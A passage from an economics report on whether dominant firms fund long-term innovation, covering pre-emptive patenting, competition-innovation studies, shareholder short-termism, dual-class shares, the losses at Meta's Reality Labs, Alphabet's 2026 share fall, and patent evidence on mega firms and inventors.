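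The Gilbert–Newbery argument therefore shows that a dominant firm may spend a lot to control a technology, which is weaker than showing that the public will get it. (Buying a rival company and ending its project can have the same effect.)

A firm may leave a patent unused without intending to block competitors. *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* models a firm that is uncertain about demand and technology, so it patents an invention early and then waits. In that model, forcing firms to develop their unused patents would probably discourage research. According to Walsh (2016), some scholars regard leaving pre-emptive patents unused as sound strategy, while others see it as evidence of a broken patent system.

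The incumbent's advantage in bidding also depends on a ban or practical obstacle that prevents the winner from selling the patent afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that a newcomer who won could sell to the incumbent, or buy the incumbent's business. In the original example, without the costly factory, a sale would raise the two firms' combined profit from $400 million to $625 million. If they split the extra $225 million equally, a winning newcomer would get $512.5 million and the losing incumbent $112.5 million. Winning would then be worth $512.5 million to either firm, because the incumbent would get $625 million if it won and $112.5 million if it lost. The two values would be equal however the firms split the extra profit. The firm that is better at research would therefore win the race.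 One firm would still control the market, but the invention would not have required a large incumbent.

### Competition and innovation in the data

Most markets lie somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, after an allowance for the cost of capital, so a score of 1 meant firms were only covering their costs.

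Their fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.947, or a margin of about 5%. On that curve, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 64% as much patenting as one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 69%.

To explain the shape, Aghion and colleagues modelled industries with two firms each. Suppose a firm with better technology than its rival earns $100 million and the rival earns nothing. If their technology is equal, each might earn $50 million by colluding or nothing by competing fiercely. Fierce competition gives equal firms more reason to innovate, because moving ahead raises profit by $100 million instead of $50 million. But it discourages a firm that is behind, because catching up would earn it nothing instead of $50 million.

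The balance between these effects changes because competition also alters how many industries have equally advanced firms. When competition is weak, these firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition would increase innovation. Intense competition gives laggards little reason to catch up, so most industries stay uneven and more competition would reduce innovation. The model also predicts wider technology gaps in more competitive industries and a steeper curve where firms are equally advanced, and the British data fit both predictions.

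Innovation can reduce competition, since a successful inventor may drive out rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority, and found the same shape of relationship between competition and innovation. Correa (2011), in *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process*, argued that these policy changes and the other variables used alongside them were not independent of innovation. Correa also found that the relationship in the same data changed in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new patent appeals court, and that it was not significant from 1983 to 1994.

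Studies of American manufacturing disagree about how competition affects innovation. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that listed manufacturers innovated slightly less as competition increased. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological progress in more competitive manufacturing industries, whether they measured it by patents or by productivity. Hashmi suggests that the British and American results differ because British firms were more often level with their rivals in technology, but adds that differences in the data may also be responsible. A difference between British and American firms doesn't explain why the two American studies disagree.

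The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He reproduced the inverted U with different methods, but only by assuming, as the original study did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also doubted whether profit margins and patent counts measure competition and innovation well.

Even if the inverted U is real, it is a poor guide to the largest technology companies. The British industries had average margins of roughly 0% to 15%, so the curve covers few markets with profits close to a monopolist's. Aghion and colleagues also assumed that when a leader innovates, its rival automatically copies the leader's previous technology. The leader can never get further ahead, so it does no research. The model therefore excludes a dominant firm that spends fifteen years extending its lead, and annual patent counts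 would be a poor measure of such a project.

### Does fear of displacement make incumbents invest?

Defenders of dominant firms often argue that the threat of losing everything keeps these firms inventive. The example partly supports this, since raising p from zero to one increases the $50 method's value to the incumbent from $225 million to $625 million. But a threatened firm can also try to reduce the threat. If outbidding the newcomer would leave the incumbent with just under $225 million a year, it would do better to spend up to $175 million a year keeping newcomers out while still earning its old $400 million.

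Katz and Shelanski worry that exclusionary practices keep out newcomers, and they add that these practices also reduce the pressure on the incumbent to innovate. They cite the case against Microsoft, in which the American government argued that the company had used such practices against Netscape, a web browser company that threatened its position. A firm that fears newcomers is therefore more likely to respond with research if it has no easy way to block their entry.

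Some evidence suggests that firms with a large market share have a strong motive to innovate. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review work they did with Richard Blundell in the 1990s on listed British companies. That work used expert surveys that had identified more than 4,000 important innovations. Industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports went on to innovate more. Within an industry, however, firms with a higher market share innovated more, and an innovation raised their stock market value by more. This is what one would expect if dominant firms gain extra from keeping rivals out. Together, the findings mean that a leading firm can be its industry's best innovator even though the industry would innovate more with stronger competition.

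Other studies have found that firms that are behind try harder to innovate. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three, published between 1995 and 2004, in which being a challenger increased the incentive to innovate and being a defender reduced it.

In theory, the leader in a long patent race may discourage its challengers or be overtaken by them. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts models in which past research gives no lead with models in which even a tiny lead is decisive. If experience matters and progress is predictable, challengers may give up because they know they can't win. Gilbert compares the leader to a yacht that only has to block the wind of the boats behind it. If progress is uncertain, a challenger can overtake the leader, and a leader with a large stock of knowledge may relax while the challenger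 works harder. Long-term projects involve both accumulated experience and a lot of uncertainty, so we can't tell from theory alone how hard a dominant firm will try.

Evidence from competition law counts against the idea that firms need shelter from competition to innovate. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* covers 68 countries from 1991 to 2015 and finds that stricter laws were associated with more patents per firm, more citations to those patents and more exploratory work. The laws may not have caused these increases, because countries that tighten them may also be improving other things that help inventors. But if ambitious research generally required weak competition, stricter laws should be associated with less of it.

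### Replacing a product and entering a new market

A new product reduces a dominant firm's existing profit only if it takes sales from the old one. Suppose a secure firm earns $400 million a year from an existing product and could develop another that would earn $1 billion. If the new product wiped out the old one, the firm would gain $600 million. If the new product belonged to a separate market, the firm would gain the full $1 billion, the same as a newcomer with equal costs. It would gain even more if the new product increased demand for the old one. Chen and Schwartz point out in *Product Innovation Incentives* that the view that monopolists resist innovation assumes the two products are substitutes.

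Even a substitute for a monopolist's existing product may be worth more to the monopolist than to a newcomer, because the monopolist can sell both versions and charge different customers different prices. In Chen and Schwartz's model, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to introduce a new product than a newcomer competing with the old one if and only if the new product is of higher quality. But when the new product makes the old one worthless, Gilbert concludes that a competitor has the stronger incentive, because it gains at least as much from the new product and has less old profit to lose.

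The same company can therefore invest boldly in one technology and reluctantly in another. Google had no car sales to lose by developing a self-driving car, but before 2022 it had to consider that a chatbot might reduce its advertising revenue from search. A carmaker, by contrast, could lose sales by developing self-driving taxis if they led people to buy fewer cars.

Dominance in one market neither discourages a firm from entering another nor gives it an extra reason to, unless the new product would strengthen or protect the old one. More competition in the firm's home market would affect such a project mainly by reducing the cash available for it.

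## Who can keep a loss-making project alive, and who can stop it

A firm can have enough cash for a fifteen-year project and still end it in the third year because someone in charge loses patience. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance each year of dropping the project for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a bad quarter or a change of boss. The project then has only a 21% chance of lasting fifteen years (0.9¹⁵). If the yearly risk is 3%, the chance rises to 63%. Having cash reduces this risk only if the people who control the cash are willing to keep funding losses.

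### The people who can end a project

Shareholders rarely vote on individual projects, but they elect the directors and can sell their shares. A low share price may attract a takeover, or an activist investor who buys a stake and campaigns for changes. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked Meta, the owner of Facebook, in an open letter to cap its spending on virtual reality at $5 billion a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, held most of the votes and could ignore the request. Meta cut jobs soon afterwards, but the loss at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023.

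Lenders have little say while a firm keeps to the terms of its loans. Those terms often include covenants, such as a promise to keep profit above some multiple of the interest bill. If the firm breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or insist on changes, and a loss-making project is an obvious thing to cut. A lender can also refuse to renew a loan when it falls due. A firm that pays for the project from its own cash avoids this pressure from lenders until the cash runs out.

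The board of directors approves the largest budgets and can replace the chief executive. If a subsidiary runs the project, the parent company can stop funding it, as General Motors did with its robotaxi company Cruise in 2024.

A new chief executive has a reason to end a loss-making project, since the losses will look like a predecessor's mistake. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that firms were more likely to sell off failed acquisitions around the time the chief executive changed. Acquisitions differ from research projects, but the motive for ending them is similar. Apple began work on its Newton handheld computer in 1987 and dropped it in 1998, soon after Steve Jobs returned to run the company. Apple had been close to bankruptcy, so this may well have been the right decision.

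### Does the stock market make firms impatient?

Many managers say they would sacrifice long-term value to please investors. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the firm a little value, though a three-month delay hardly matters to a fifteen-year project. These are stated intentions, but *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found matching behaviour in company accounts. Firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending.

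If stock-market pressure harms research, a company's inventions should get worse after it lists its shares. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't prove much, because a company may choose to list when it has already had its best ideas. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. Withdrawal isn't random either, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each application, because a falling market makes companies withdraw whatever the state of their research.

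Bernstein found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but didn't change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed did less influential work, and the companies bought more inventions from outside. Impatient shareholders are only one possible explanation. Inventors with valuable shares may have left because they could afford to, and going public gives a company money to buy technology it would otherwise have had to develop.

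Institutional shareholders, such as pension and mutual funds, seem to help companies innovate. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) studied about 800 American companies in the 1990s. Companies with ten percentage points more institutional ownership typically had about 7% more patents, weighted by citations. To check that institutions weren't just picking inventive companies, the paper also examined ownership changes that followed when a company joined the S&P 500, an index that many funds track.

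Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales concluded that well-informed owners can tell bad luck from bad management, which makes it safer for a manager to try something risky. Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profit if institutions owned more of the company. The link between institutional ownership and innovation was also stronger where competition was intense. If the reason for the link were that institutions force lazy managers to work, it should have been strongest where competition was weak. If the three economists are right, a long project may be better off with attentive shareholders than with passive ones.

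Evidence on whether frequent financial reporting reduces investment is mixed. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that between 1950 and 1970, American companies invested less after they had to report more often. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no such effect in Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014.

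Sceptics doubt that short-termism does much harm. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan (2018) pointed out that critics had been accusing American companies of it for decades. If the critics had been right in the 1980s, he argued, profits should have suffered by the 2010s, but profits were high. Listed companies would also have left many good long-term projects to venture capital funds, which should then have earned exceptional returns. But returns on funds started since the late 1990s were unexceptional.

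Mark Roe argued in *Missing the Target* (2022) that critics confuse individual companies with the whole economy. A company that returns cash to shareholders may free it for another company to invest. Total American spending on research had risen, and investors had put some of the world's highest valuations on companies such as Amazon, which made little profit for years.

Kaplan and Roe have a strong case against the claim that impatience is ruining the economy. Their evidence is weaker for projects that take fifteen years, because venture capital funds, with their ten-year limit, would have passed over those projects too. Drug companies also run fewer trials of cancer treatments that take a long time to test, although patent terms may be to blame. High profits are also weak evidence that firms haven't neglected projects whose benefits would mostly have gone to others. In Terry's model, pressure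 to meet forecasts raises firms' value by restraining wasteful managers, but leaves the public worse off because it reduces research with large spillovers.

### Shares with extra votes

Founders can protect themselves from impatient shareholders with dual-class shares, which give insiders a larger fraction of the votes than of the company. Alphabet has ordinary shares with one vote, founders' shares with ten and a third class with none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a little over half the votes. In a letter to investors before Google's 2004 listing, they wrote that they would fund projects with only a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars in the long run.

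If insiders own a fraction s of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, the insiders' fraction of the votes is

10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s).

This exceeds one half when s is above 1/11, so slightly more than 9% of the company is enough for control. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and has 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026).

Selling new voting shares gradually reduces a founder's control. In October 2026 Meta announced a class of non-voting shares and planned to give shareholders one for each share they owned. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, notes that Meta could use the new shares to raise cash, buy companies and recruit AI researchers without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Zuckerberg could also sell his own non-voting shares to pay a proposed Californian wealth tax. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal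 penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports Meta's warning that, without the new class, his voting power could fall to about 53% or lower.

Union pension funds and other shareholders sued in Delaware to stop the plan. They argue that it would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares while cementing his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. A company filing shows that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before he lost his majority, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Meta can therefore hardly argue that its need for money was about to end his control.

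Investors seem to value founder control most in young companies. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of share. The dual-class companies had higher valuations when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years, which is less time than a long-horizon project takes. A founder can keep the votes even if their judgement gets worse or the business outgrows it.

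### Tolerating early failure

Theory gives a good reason to protect people who try new things. In *Motivating Innovation*, Gustavo Manso (2011) modelled a manager who can use a familiar method or explore a new one. Exploring will probably go worse at first, but the manager can keep using the new method if it works.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds with probability p in any year. The new method either always works or never does, and the chance that it works is g. A manager who tries the new method for one year, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 2g + (1 − g)p successes over two years, compared with 2p from using the familiar method throughout. If p is 60%, trying the new method is better for the firm whenever g is above about 43%.

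If the firm pays the manager the same bonus for each success but fires anyone who fails in the first year, exploring brings the manager 2g bonuses on average, and the familiar method brings p + p², or 0.96. The manager will explore only if g is above 48%. If the firm pays bonuses only for the first year, g has to be above 60%. In both cases, the firm loses some experiments it would have wanted.

Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. It may even pay more for early failure than for early success, because early success can suggest that the manager stuck with the familiar method. A company could apply this by combining share options that a manager can't cash in for years with a generous payment on dismissal. Some research grants follow the same principle.

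In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Some received half of their profits from every round, and others received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. The second group experimented more and found the best location more often. The threat of early dismissal made people experiment less. A lemonade stand is much simpler than a chip laboratory, but the experiment isolates the effect of timing, which is almost impossible to do with real companies.

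### Why a rich funder finds it hard to stop

People with weak projects can take advantage of a patient funder. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) explained how in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. Suppose a good project costs $1 billion and pays off quickly. A poor one looks the same at the start, but needs a second $1 billion and then returns only $1.3 billion. The funder would lose $700 million on the poor project, and would never have knowingly agreed to it. But once the first billion is spent, it makes sense to spend another billion to get $1.3 billion back.

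A rich funder will therefore carry on, and managers who expect this have little reason to hold back poor proposals. Economists call this a *soft budget constraint*, a term János Kornai introduced to describe how socialist governments kept rescuing loss-making state firms. The project loses money overall even though each decision to continue is rational when the funder makes it and isn't swayed by money already spent.

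A funder with only $1 billion would need another funder for the second stage. In the model, the first funder then supervises the project less carefully, because the second will take part of the gain. If the finished project is worth only $900 million as a result, nobody pays for the second stage. Managers foresee this and stop proposing poor projects. But small funders may also turn away slow projects that would have been profitable. Because a large firm can pay for long projects itself, its threat to stop funding them is less believable.

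A firm can forgive a person for failing without continuing the project, so Manso's advice need not make this problem worse. In the example, the manager who fails with the new method drops it but keeps the job. Similarly, Astro Teller, the head of Alphabet's experimental division X, said in a 2016 talk that X had given bonuses to teams that shut down their own projects.

### Reality Labs

Reality Labs makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. Its operating losses, with Meta's expectations for 2026 and 2027, are as follows.

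| Year | Operating loss |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |
| 2026 | $18–19 billion (expected) |
| 2027 | about $15 billion (expected) |

TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the division's total losses from late 2020 to the end of June 2026 at nearly $88 billion. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that it lost another $4.13 billion from July to September on revenue of $443 million, bringing the total to about $92 billion. Meta (2026) reported a company-wide operating profit of $13.0 billion for the same three months. Without Reality Labs, that profit would have been about $17.1 billion, so the division's loss offset about a quarter of the operating profit from the rest of the company.

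As an owner, Zuckerberg bears only about 13% of these losses and would get the same share of any profit. His financial interest in a good decision is therefore similar to that of other shareholders, in proportion to what they own. But if he enjoys building the technology or wants to be known for it, he gets all of that benefit while the other shareholders bear most of the losses.

Zuckerberg decided on the cuts himself. On Meta's earnings call in October 2026, he said that the company would invest in virtual reality more slowly and put its AI work first. Output Lag reports that Meta will release new headsets only when it has major breakthroughs. Dual-class shares had protected Reality Labs from outside investors for years, but they couldn't protect it once Zuckerberg himself preferred to invest in AI.

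It is still unclear whether it was a bad project. Headset sales are falling, but revenue from AI glasses is growing, and Zuckerberg expects the division to move towards profit after 2027. In Manso's model, a patient owner would wait for this kind of late success, while in Dewatripont and Maskin's, a rich owner would keep paying even if success would never cover the cost. An outsider would have trouble telling from the losses which of these is happening.

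### Alphabet's fall in October 2026

Even a founder-controlled company is exposed to falls in its share price. On 29 October 2026, the day after Alphabet published its quarterly results, its shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since Google's listing in 2004. The company lost about $482 billion in market value.

Press accounts disagree about why Alphabet's stock fell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, attributes the fall to Google's search business, where revenue grew by 12% rather than the 15% analysts had expected. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) also cites weak advertising sales and competition from chatbots. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) put more weight on AI spending.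 The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) gives both explanations.

Alphabet's capital expenditure for the quarter was $51.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. Investors had already reacted badly in July, when Alphabet's shares fell 7% in the week it raised its spending forecast and reported its first negative free cash flow as a listed company, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). Search revenue was still growing by 17% at the time.

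By October, investors already knew about the negative cash flow, but the slowdown in search was new. Bank of America's analysts cited the slowdown when they cut their share price target, so it probably triggered the fall. Spending probably made the fall larger, because profits from search help pay for the data centres. We can't determine how much each contributed from a single day's share price.

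Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the division that contains most of Alphabet's more speculative projects, lost $2.05 billion in one quarter. That was about 5% of the company's operating profit of $40.6 billion. Shareholders who wanted to close the division could sell their shares, but couldn't outvote the founders.

The fall also did little damage to Alphabet's ability to raise money. To raise $50 billion, the company would have had to sell new shares worth about 1.3% of its market value before the fall and about 1.5% after it. A long period of negative free cash flow would be more serious, because Alphabet would have to keep going back to lenders and investors, as its robotaxi company Waymo already does. The founders' votes don't oblige lenders or investors to provide the money.

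## What patent and publication records show about large firms

If cash, scale and patient owners help large firms do difficult research, the effect should appear in what these firms produce. Economists have looked for it for decades in research budgets, patents and scientific papers. Large firms spend heavily on research and produce many patents and papers, but a group of smaller firms with the same total staff and money might do as much.

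### Research spending and firm size

George Symeonidis's 1996 survey, *Innovation, Firm Size and Market Structure*, found that above some minimum size, research spending rose roughly in proportion to firm size. One large firm therefore spent about as much on research as ten firms a tenth its size. Symeonidis also found little evidence that firms in concentrated industries generally spend a larger share of their sales on research. He allowed that size or concentration can help under certain conditions, such as when each project has high costs that the firm can't recover. Many long-term projects have such costs.

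In a 1989 review, Wesley Cohen and Richard Levin called the results on firm size and market structure fragile. These results often changed or vanished once a study accounted for differences between industries.

ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* argues that newer research supports the case for large firms as innovators. Its main evidence is *Firm Size and Innovative Performance* (Bachmann and Kataishi, 2025), a meta-regression that statistically summarizes 655 estimates from 95 studies of manufacturers, all published between 1993 and 2017. About 77% of the estimates were positive, meaning that larger firms innovated more.

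The average partial correlation was 0.13. A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring 0.13 gives about 0.017, so size accounts for less than 2% of the differences between firms that the other factors leave unexplained. The standard error was 0.071, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Other versions of the calculation gave averages between 0.08 and 0.12 with much smaller margins of error, so the relationship is probably real but weak. An earlier meta-regression of research from the same years, *Innovative performance and firm size*, found signs of publication bias, which occurs when positive results are more likely than others to be published.

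Much of the relationship may also arise because the measures don't adjust for firm size. About 38% of the estimates were based only on whether a firm had innovated at all, 27% on its patent count, and 18% on its research budget. A patent count ranks a firm with 10,000 employees and 60 patents above one with 1,000 employees and 10 patents, although the larger firm has fewer patents per employee. The meta-regression is therefore compatible with Symeonidis's finding that spending is roughly proportional to size. Bachmann and Kataishi also found that size mattered less for new products and their sales than for budgets and patents.

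ITIF treats the result as support for Schumpeter's view of market structure, but the studies measured firm size by employees or sales, which don't measure market power. ITIF also cites evidence that most American productivity growth from 1983 to 2013 came from existing firms improving their own products. But existing firms can be any size, and improving a current product doesn't have to take long.

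### New combinations of technology

Stronger evidence for large firms comes from a Federal Reserve working paper on patents that combine technologies for the first time. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues, 2025) defines mega firms as the 50 listed American companies with the highest sales in a given year. On average, they accounted for 8% of American employment, 14% of sales and 17% of patent applications.

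Patent examiners sort inventions into technical groups, of which there were 7,246 by 2016. Choi and colleagues call a patent *novel* if it combines two groups that no earlier American patent since 1976 had combined. In 2006, for example, Nike applied for a patent on a system that linked electronic devices with shoes and clothing. The patent was the first to combine the group for wireless signals with the groups for footwear and garments.

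Mega firms' share of novel patents fell from 16% in 1980 to 9% in 2001, then rose to 18% in 2016. About 65% of the rise after 2000 came from mega firms' growing share of all patents. The other 35% came from their patents becoming more likely to be novel, relative to patents overall. The fall and recovery also appear when mega firms are defined as the top 100 companies or as the top four in each industry.

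The percentages depend on which patents one counts. *Mega Firms and Recent Trends in the U.S. Innovation* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also gives the share among listed companies alone. The 2025 version adds a measure of *breakthrough* patents, the 10% that score highest for wording unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones.

| Patents counted | Mega firms' share around 2000 | Mega firms' share in 2016 |
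|---|---|---|
| Novel patents, all American applicants | 9% | 18% |
| Novel patents, listed companies only | under 14% | 32–33% |
| Breakthrough patents, all American applicants | 21% | 39% |

The breakthrough measure may overrate firms that patent heavily, because a firm that later files many similar patents makes its own earlier patent look influential.

A mega firm's patent was a little less likely than average to be novel, even though these firms' share was rising. Braguinsky and colleagues note that mega firms had a somewhat smaller share of novel patents than of all patents.

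Choi and colleagues also report that, after 2001, the same firm filed about 24% more novel patents when it was in the top 50 than when it was not, after adjusting for its sales, employment and total patents. This estimate depends on 233 moves into or out of the top 50. Firms often enter the top 50 because they have a successful new technology, so their inventions may be as much a cause of their size as a result of it.

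### What happened to the new combinations

To find out which new combinations mattered, Choi and colleagues counted *follow-on patents*, meaning later patents that use the same new pair of groups. Of the novel patents, 42% had no follow-ons within five years. Before 2001, mega firms' novel patents had about 7% fewer follow-ons than those of other firms, and afterwards they had about 13% more.

Since 2001, mega firms' novel patents have also been more likely to become *hits*, the top 1% of novel patents in each field by number of follow-ons. Other firms' novel patents had a 1.1% chance of becoming a hit, and the chance for mega firms' patents was about half a percentage point higher. The difference disappeared when Choi and colleagues counted citations instead of follow-ons.

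These counts also provide a rough test of whether technology spilled over from mega firms to others. If mega firms were keeping new technologies to themselves, they should have filed an unusually large share of the follow-ons to their own patents, but they filed about the same share as other firms did. Citations suggest less spillover, because the share of a novel patent's citations that came from its owner was about six percentage points higher for mega firms.

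Braguinsky and colleagues found that start-ups backed by venture capital also did very well. Their share of hits was about twice their share of all new combinations in both 1991–2000 and 2007–2016, and was similar to mega firms' share of hits, which was 21.2% in the later period. However, NBER's *The Role of Mega Firms in Patenting and Follow-On Innovation* reports that start-ups were more likely than established mega firms to file the follow-ons to their patents themselves.

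Some 1990s start-ups, including Google, later became mega firms. Braguinsky and colleagues found that these newer arrivals in the top 50 produced an outsized share of mega firms' recent hits. A firm that became huge within the past decade or two may still have the people and habits that made it inventive when it was small, so its record is weak evidence of how size affects a firm in the long run.

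The type of invention also changed. In the 1990s, 62% of hits combined two computing or communications technologies. In 2007–2016, about 55% combined one such technology with something else, such as a vehicle control system. Mega firms' recovery may therefore be partly due to the spread of computing into other industries, and the next technology won't necessarily favour the largest firms in the same way.

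### Does more cash lead to more novel patents?

Choi and colleagues suggest that cash helped cause the recovery. Adjusted for total assets, mega firms' cash holdings fell relative to those of other firms until the 1990s and then rose, much like their share of novel patents.

They write that a 1% increase in a firm's cash was followed within two years by a 5% increase in its novel patents, and by a 2% increase in all its patents. These figures are probably a hundred times too large. The equation relates the logarithm of cash to the change in the number of patents, which it measures as

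(new number − old number) ÷ average of the two.

The equation makes more sense if 1% more cash goes with about 0.05% more novel patents, rather than 5% more. At 5%, a 50% increase in cash would give 5 × ln(1.5), or about 2.03, but this measure can never exceed 2.

On that reading, cash explains little of the recovery. Even if mega firms had tripled their cash relative to other firms, the estimate implies they would have produced only about 5.6% more novel patents, yet their share of novel patents doubled. Cash may have larger effects over periods longer than the five years Choi and colleagues followed.

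The study also can't show that the cash caused the patents, because it didn't use an outside event that gave some firms more cash than others. A promising discovery could have brought in money and led to further patents, or a firm could have saved up because it was already planning ambitious research.

*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), by Joshua Krieger, Danielle Li and Dimitris Papanikolaou, studies something closer to an experiment. When the American government extended Medicare, its health insurance for older people, to cover prescription drugs, companies that already sold suitable drugs gained more than others. Those companies then developed more drugs, especially chemically novel ones. This is better evidence that a firm's own money pays for risky research, though it covers drug companies in general, not just the largest.

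Choi and colleagues' second explanation is that mega firms assembled inventors with a wider range of expertise. Since around 2000, these firms' teams have covered more technical fields relative to other firms' teams, even after adjusting for team size. This fits Nelson's argument about a broad technological base. But the result is partly built into the definition of a novel patent, because a team with experience in several fields is more likely to produce something that spans two of them.

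### Inventors who join large firms

A mega firm can raise its share of novel patents by hiring people who would have invented something elsewhere. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) begins with a model in which an established firm hires such people to protect itself.

A dominant firm can outbid a newcomer for an inventor, then leave the inventor's idea unused because introducing it would cost more than it would add to the firm's profit. The same reasoning applies to a patent that a dominant firm buys and shelves.

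If this happens often, inventors who join established firms should earn more and invent less. Akcigit and Goldschlag tested this prediction using the job histories of about 760,000 American inventors from 2000 to 2016. They defined an incumbent as a firm more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and a young firm as one no more than five years old. They paired inventors who joined incumbents with inventors of similar age, industry and past performance who joined young firms.

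After the move, the inventors at incumbents earned 12.6% more than their counterparts but applied for about 6% fewer patents, and their patents received about 12% fewer citations. The share of the citations in their patents that went to their employer's earlier patents was about 38% higher, which suggests they were mostly extending what the firm already did.

Akcigit and Goldschlag say that these estimates are not causal. An inventor who wants a secure job may choose a large firm and also care less about patenting. The inventors may have been improving production processes, which a large firm can apply to more output but is less likely to patent. Akcigit and Goldschlag also did not observe any employer shelving an idea. Their results are consistent with the model, but also with the possibility that large firms use their inventors differently.

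The share of inventors working for incumbent firms rose from about 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016. The yearly rate at which inventors started businesses fell by about 44%, from 0.64%. Akcigit and Goldschlag calculate that the shift of inventors from young firms to incumbents would by itself raise patent applications by 0.6% but lower citations by 5.3%.

These findings are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues. If a mega firm hires 100 inventors who would each have been slightly more productive at a start-up, its share of patents rises while the country's total falls. But mega firms can't only have been taking inventions from other firms, because the number of novel patents more than doubled between 2005 and 2016, and firms outside the top 50 also filed more.

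The two studies also cover different firms. Most companies with 1,000 employees are far below the top 50, and a company can be large enough to have slow committees and an old product to protect without having tens of billions of dollars to spend.

### When large firms did their own science

Scientific papers come from an earlier, less certain stage of a long project than patents do. American companies began to publish papers in large numbers between the world wars. They published three times as many in 1940 as in 1926, according to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021).

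General Electric's light bulbs show why a company might want its own scientists. The bulbs blackened with use, and engineers had tried to fix this by improving the vacuum inside them. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at the company, discovered that the tungsten filament was evaporating, so even a perfect vacuum would hardly help. He proposed filling the bulbs with an inert gas. His work on the chemistry of surfaces later won him a Nobel Prize.

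Arora and colleagues studied 469 companies from 1926 to 1940 and found that about 42% published at least one paper. Large companies published more, as did those that belonged to business groups, had heavily cited patents or operated in concentrated industries. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) puts the difference for concentrated industries at 3.5 times, although Arora and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence" about concentration.

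The pattern was strongest in fields where American universities were weak. Arora and colleagues measured weakness in part by comparing the number of academic papers by Europeans and Americans in each field. In parts of physics and chemistry, American universities had little to offer companies that led their industries, so those companies paid for the science themselves.

Companies in concentrated industries could do research with less worry that rivals would benefit. Competition law may also have encouraged research, because it had made it harder to grow by buying other companies, so firms needed new products to keep growing. This is good historical evidence for large firms, but it comes from a period when the alternatives were poor. The American government had little influence on company research before the Second World War, so the records can't show whether public funding would have worked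 as well.

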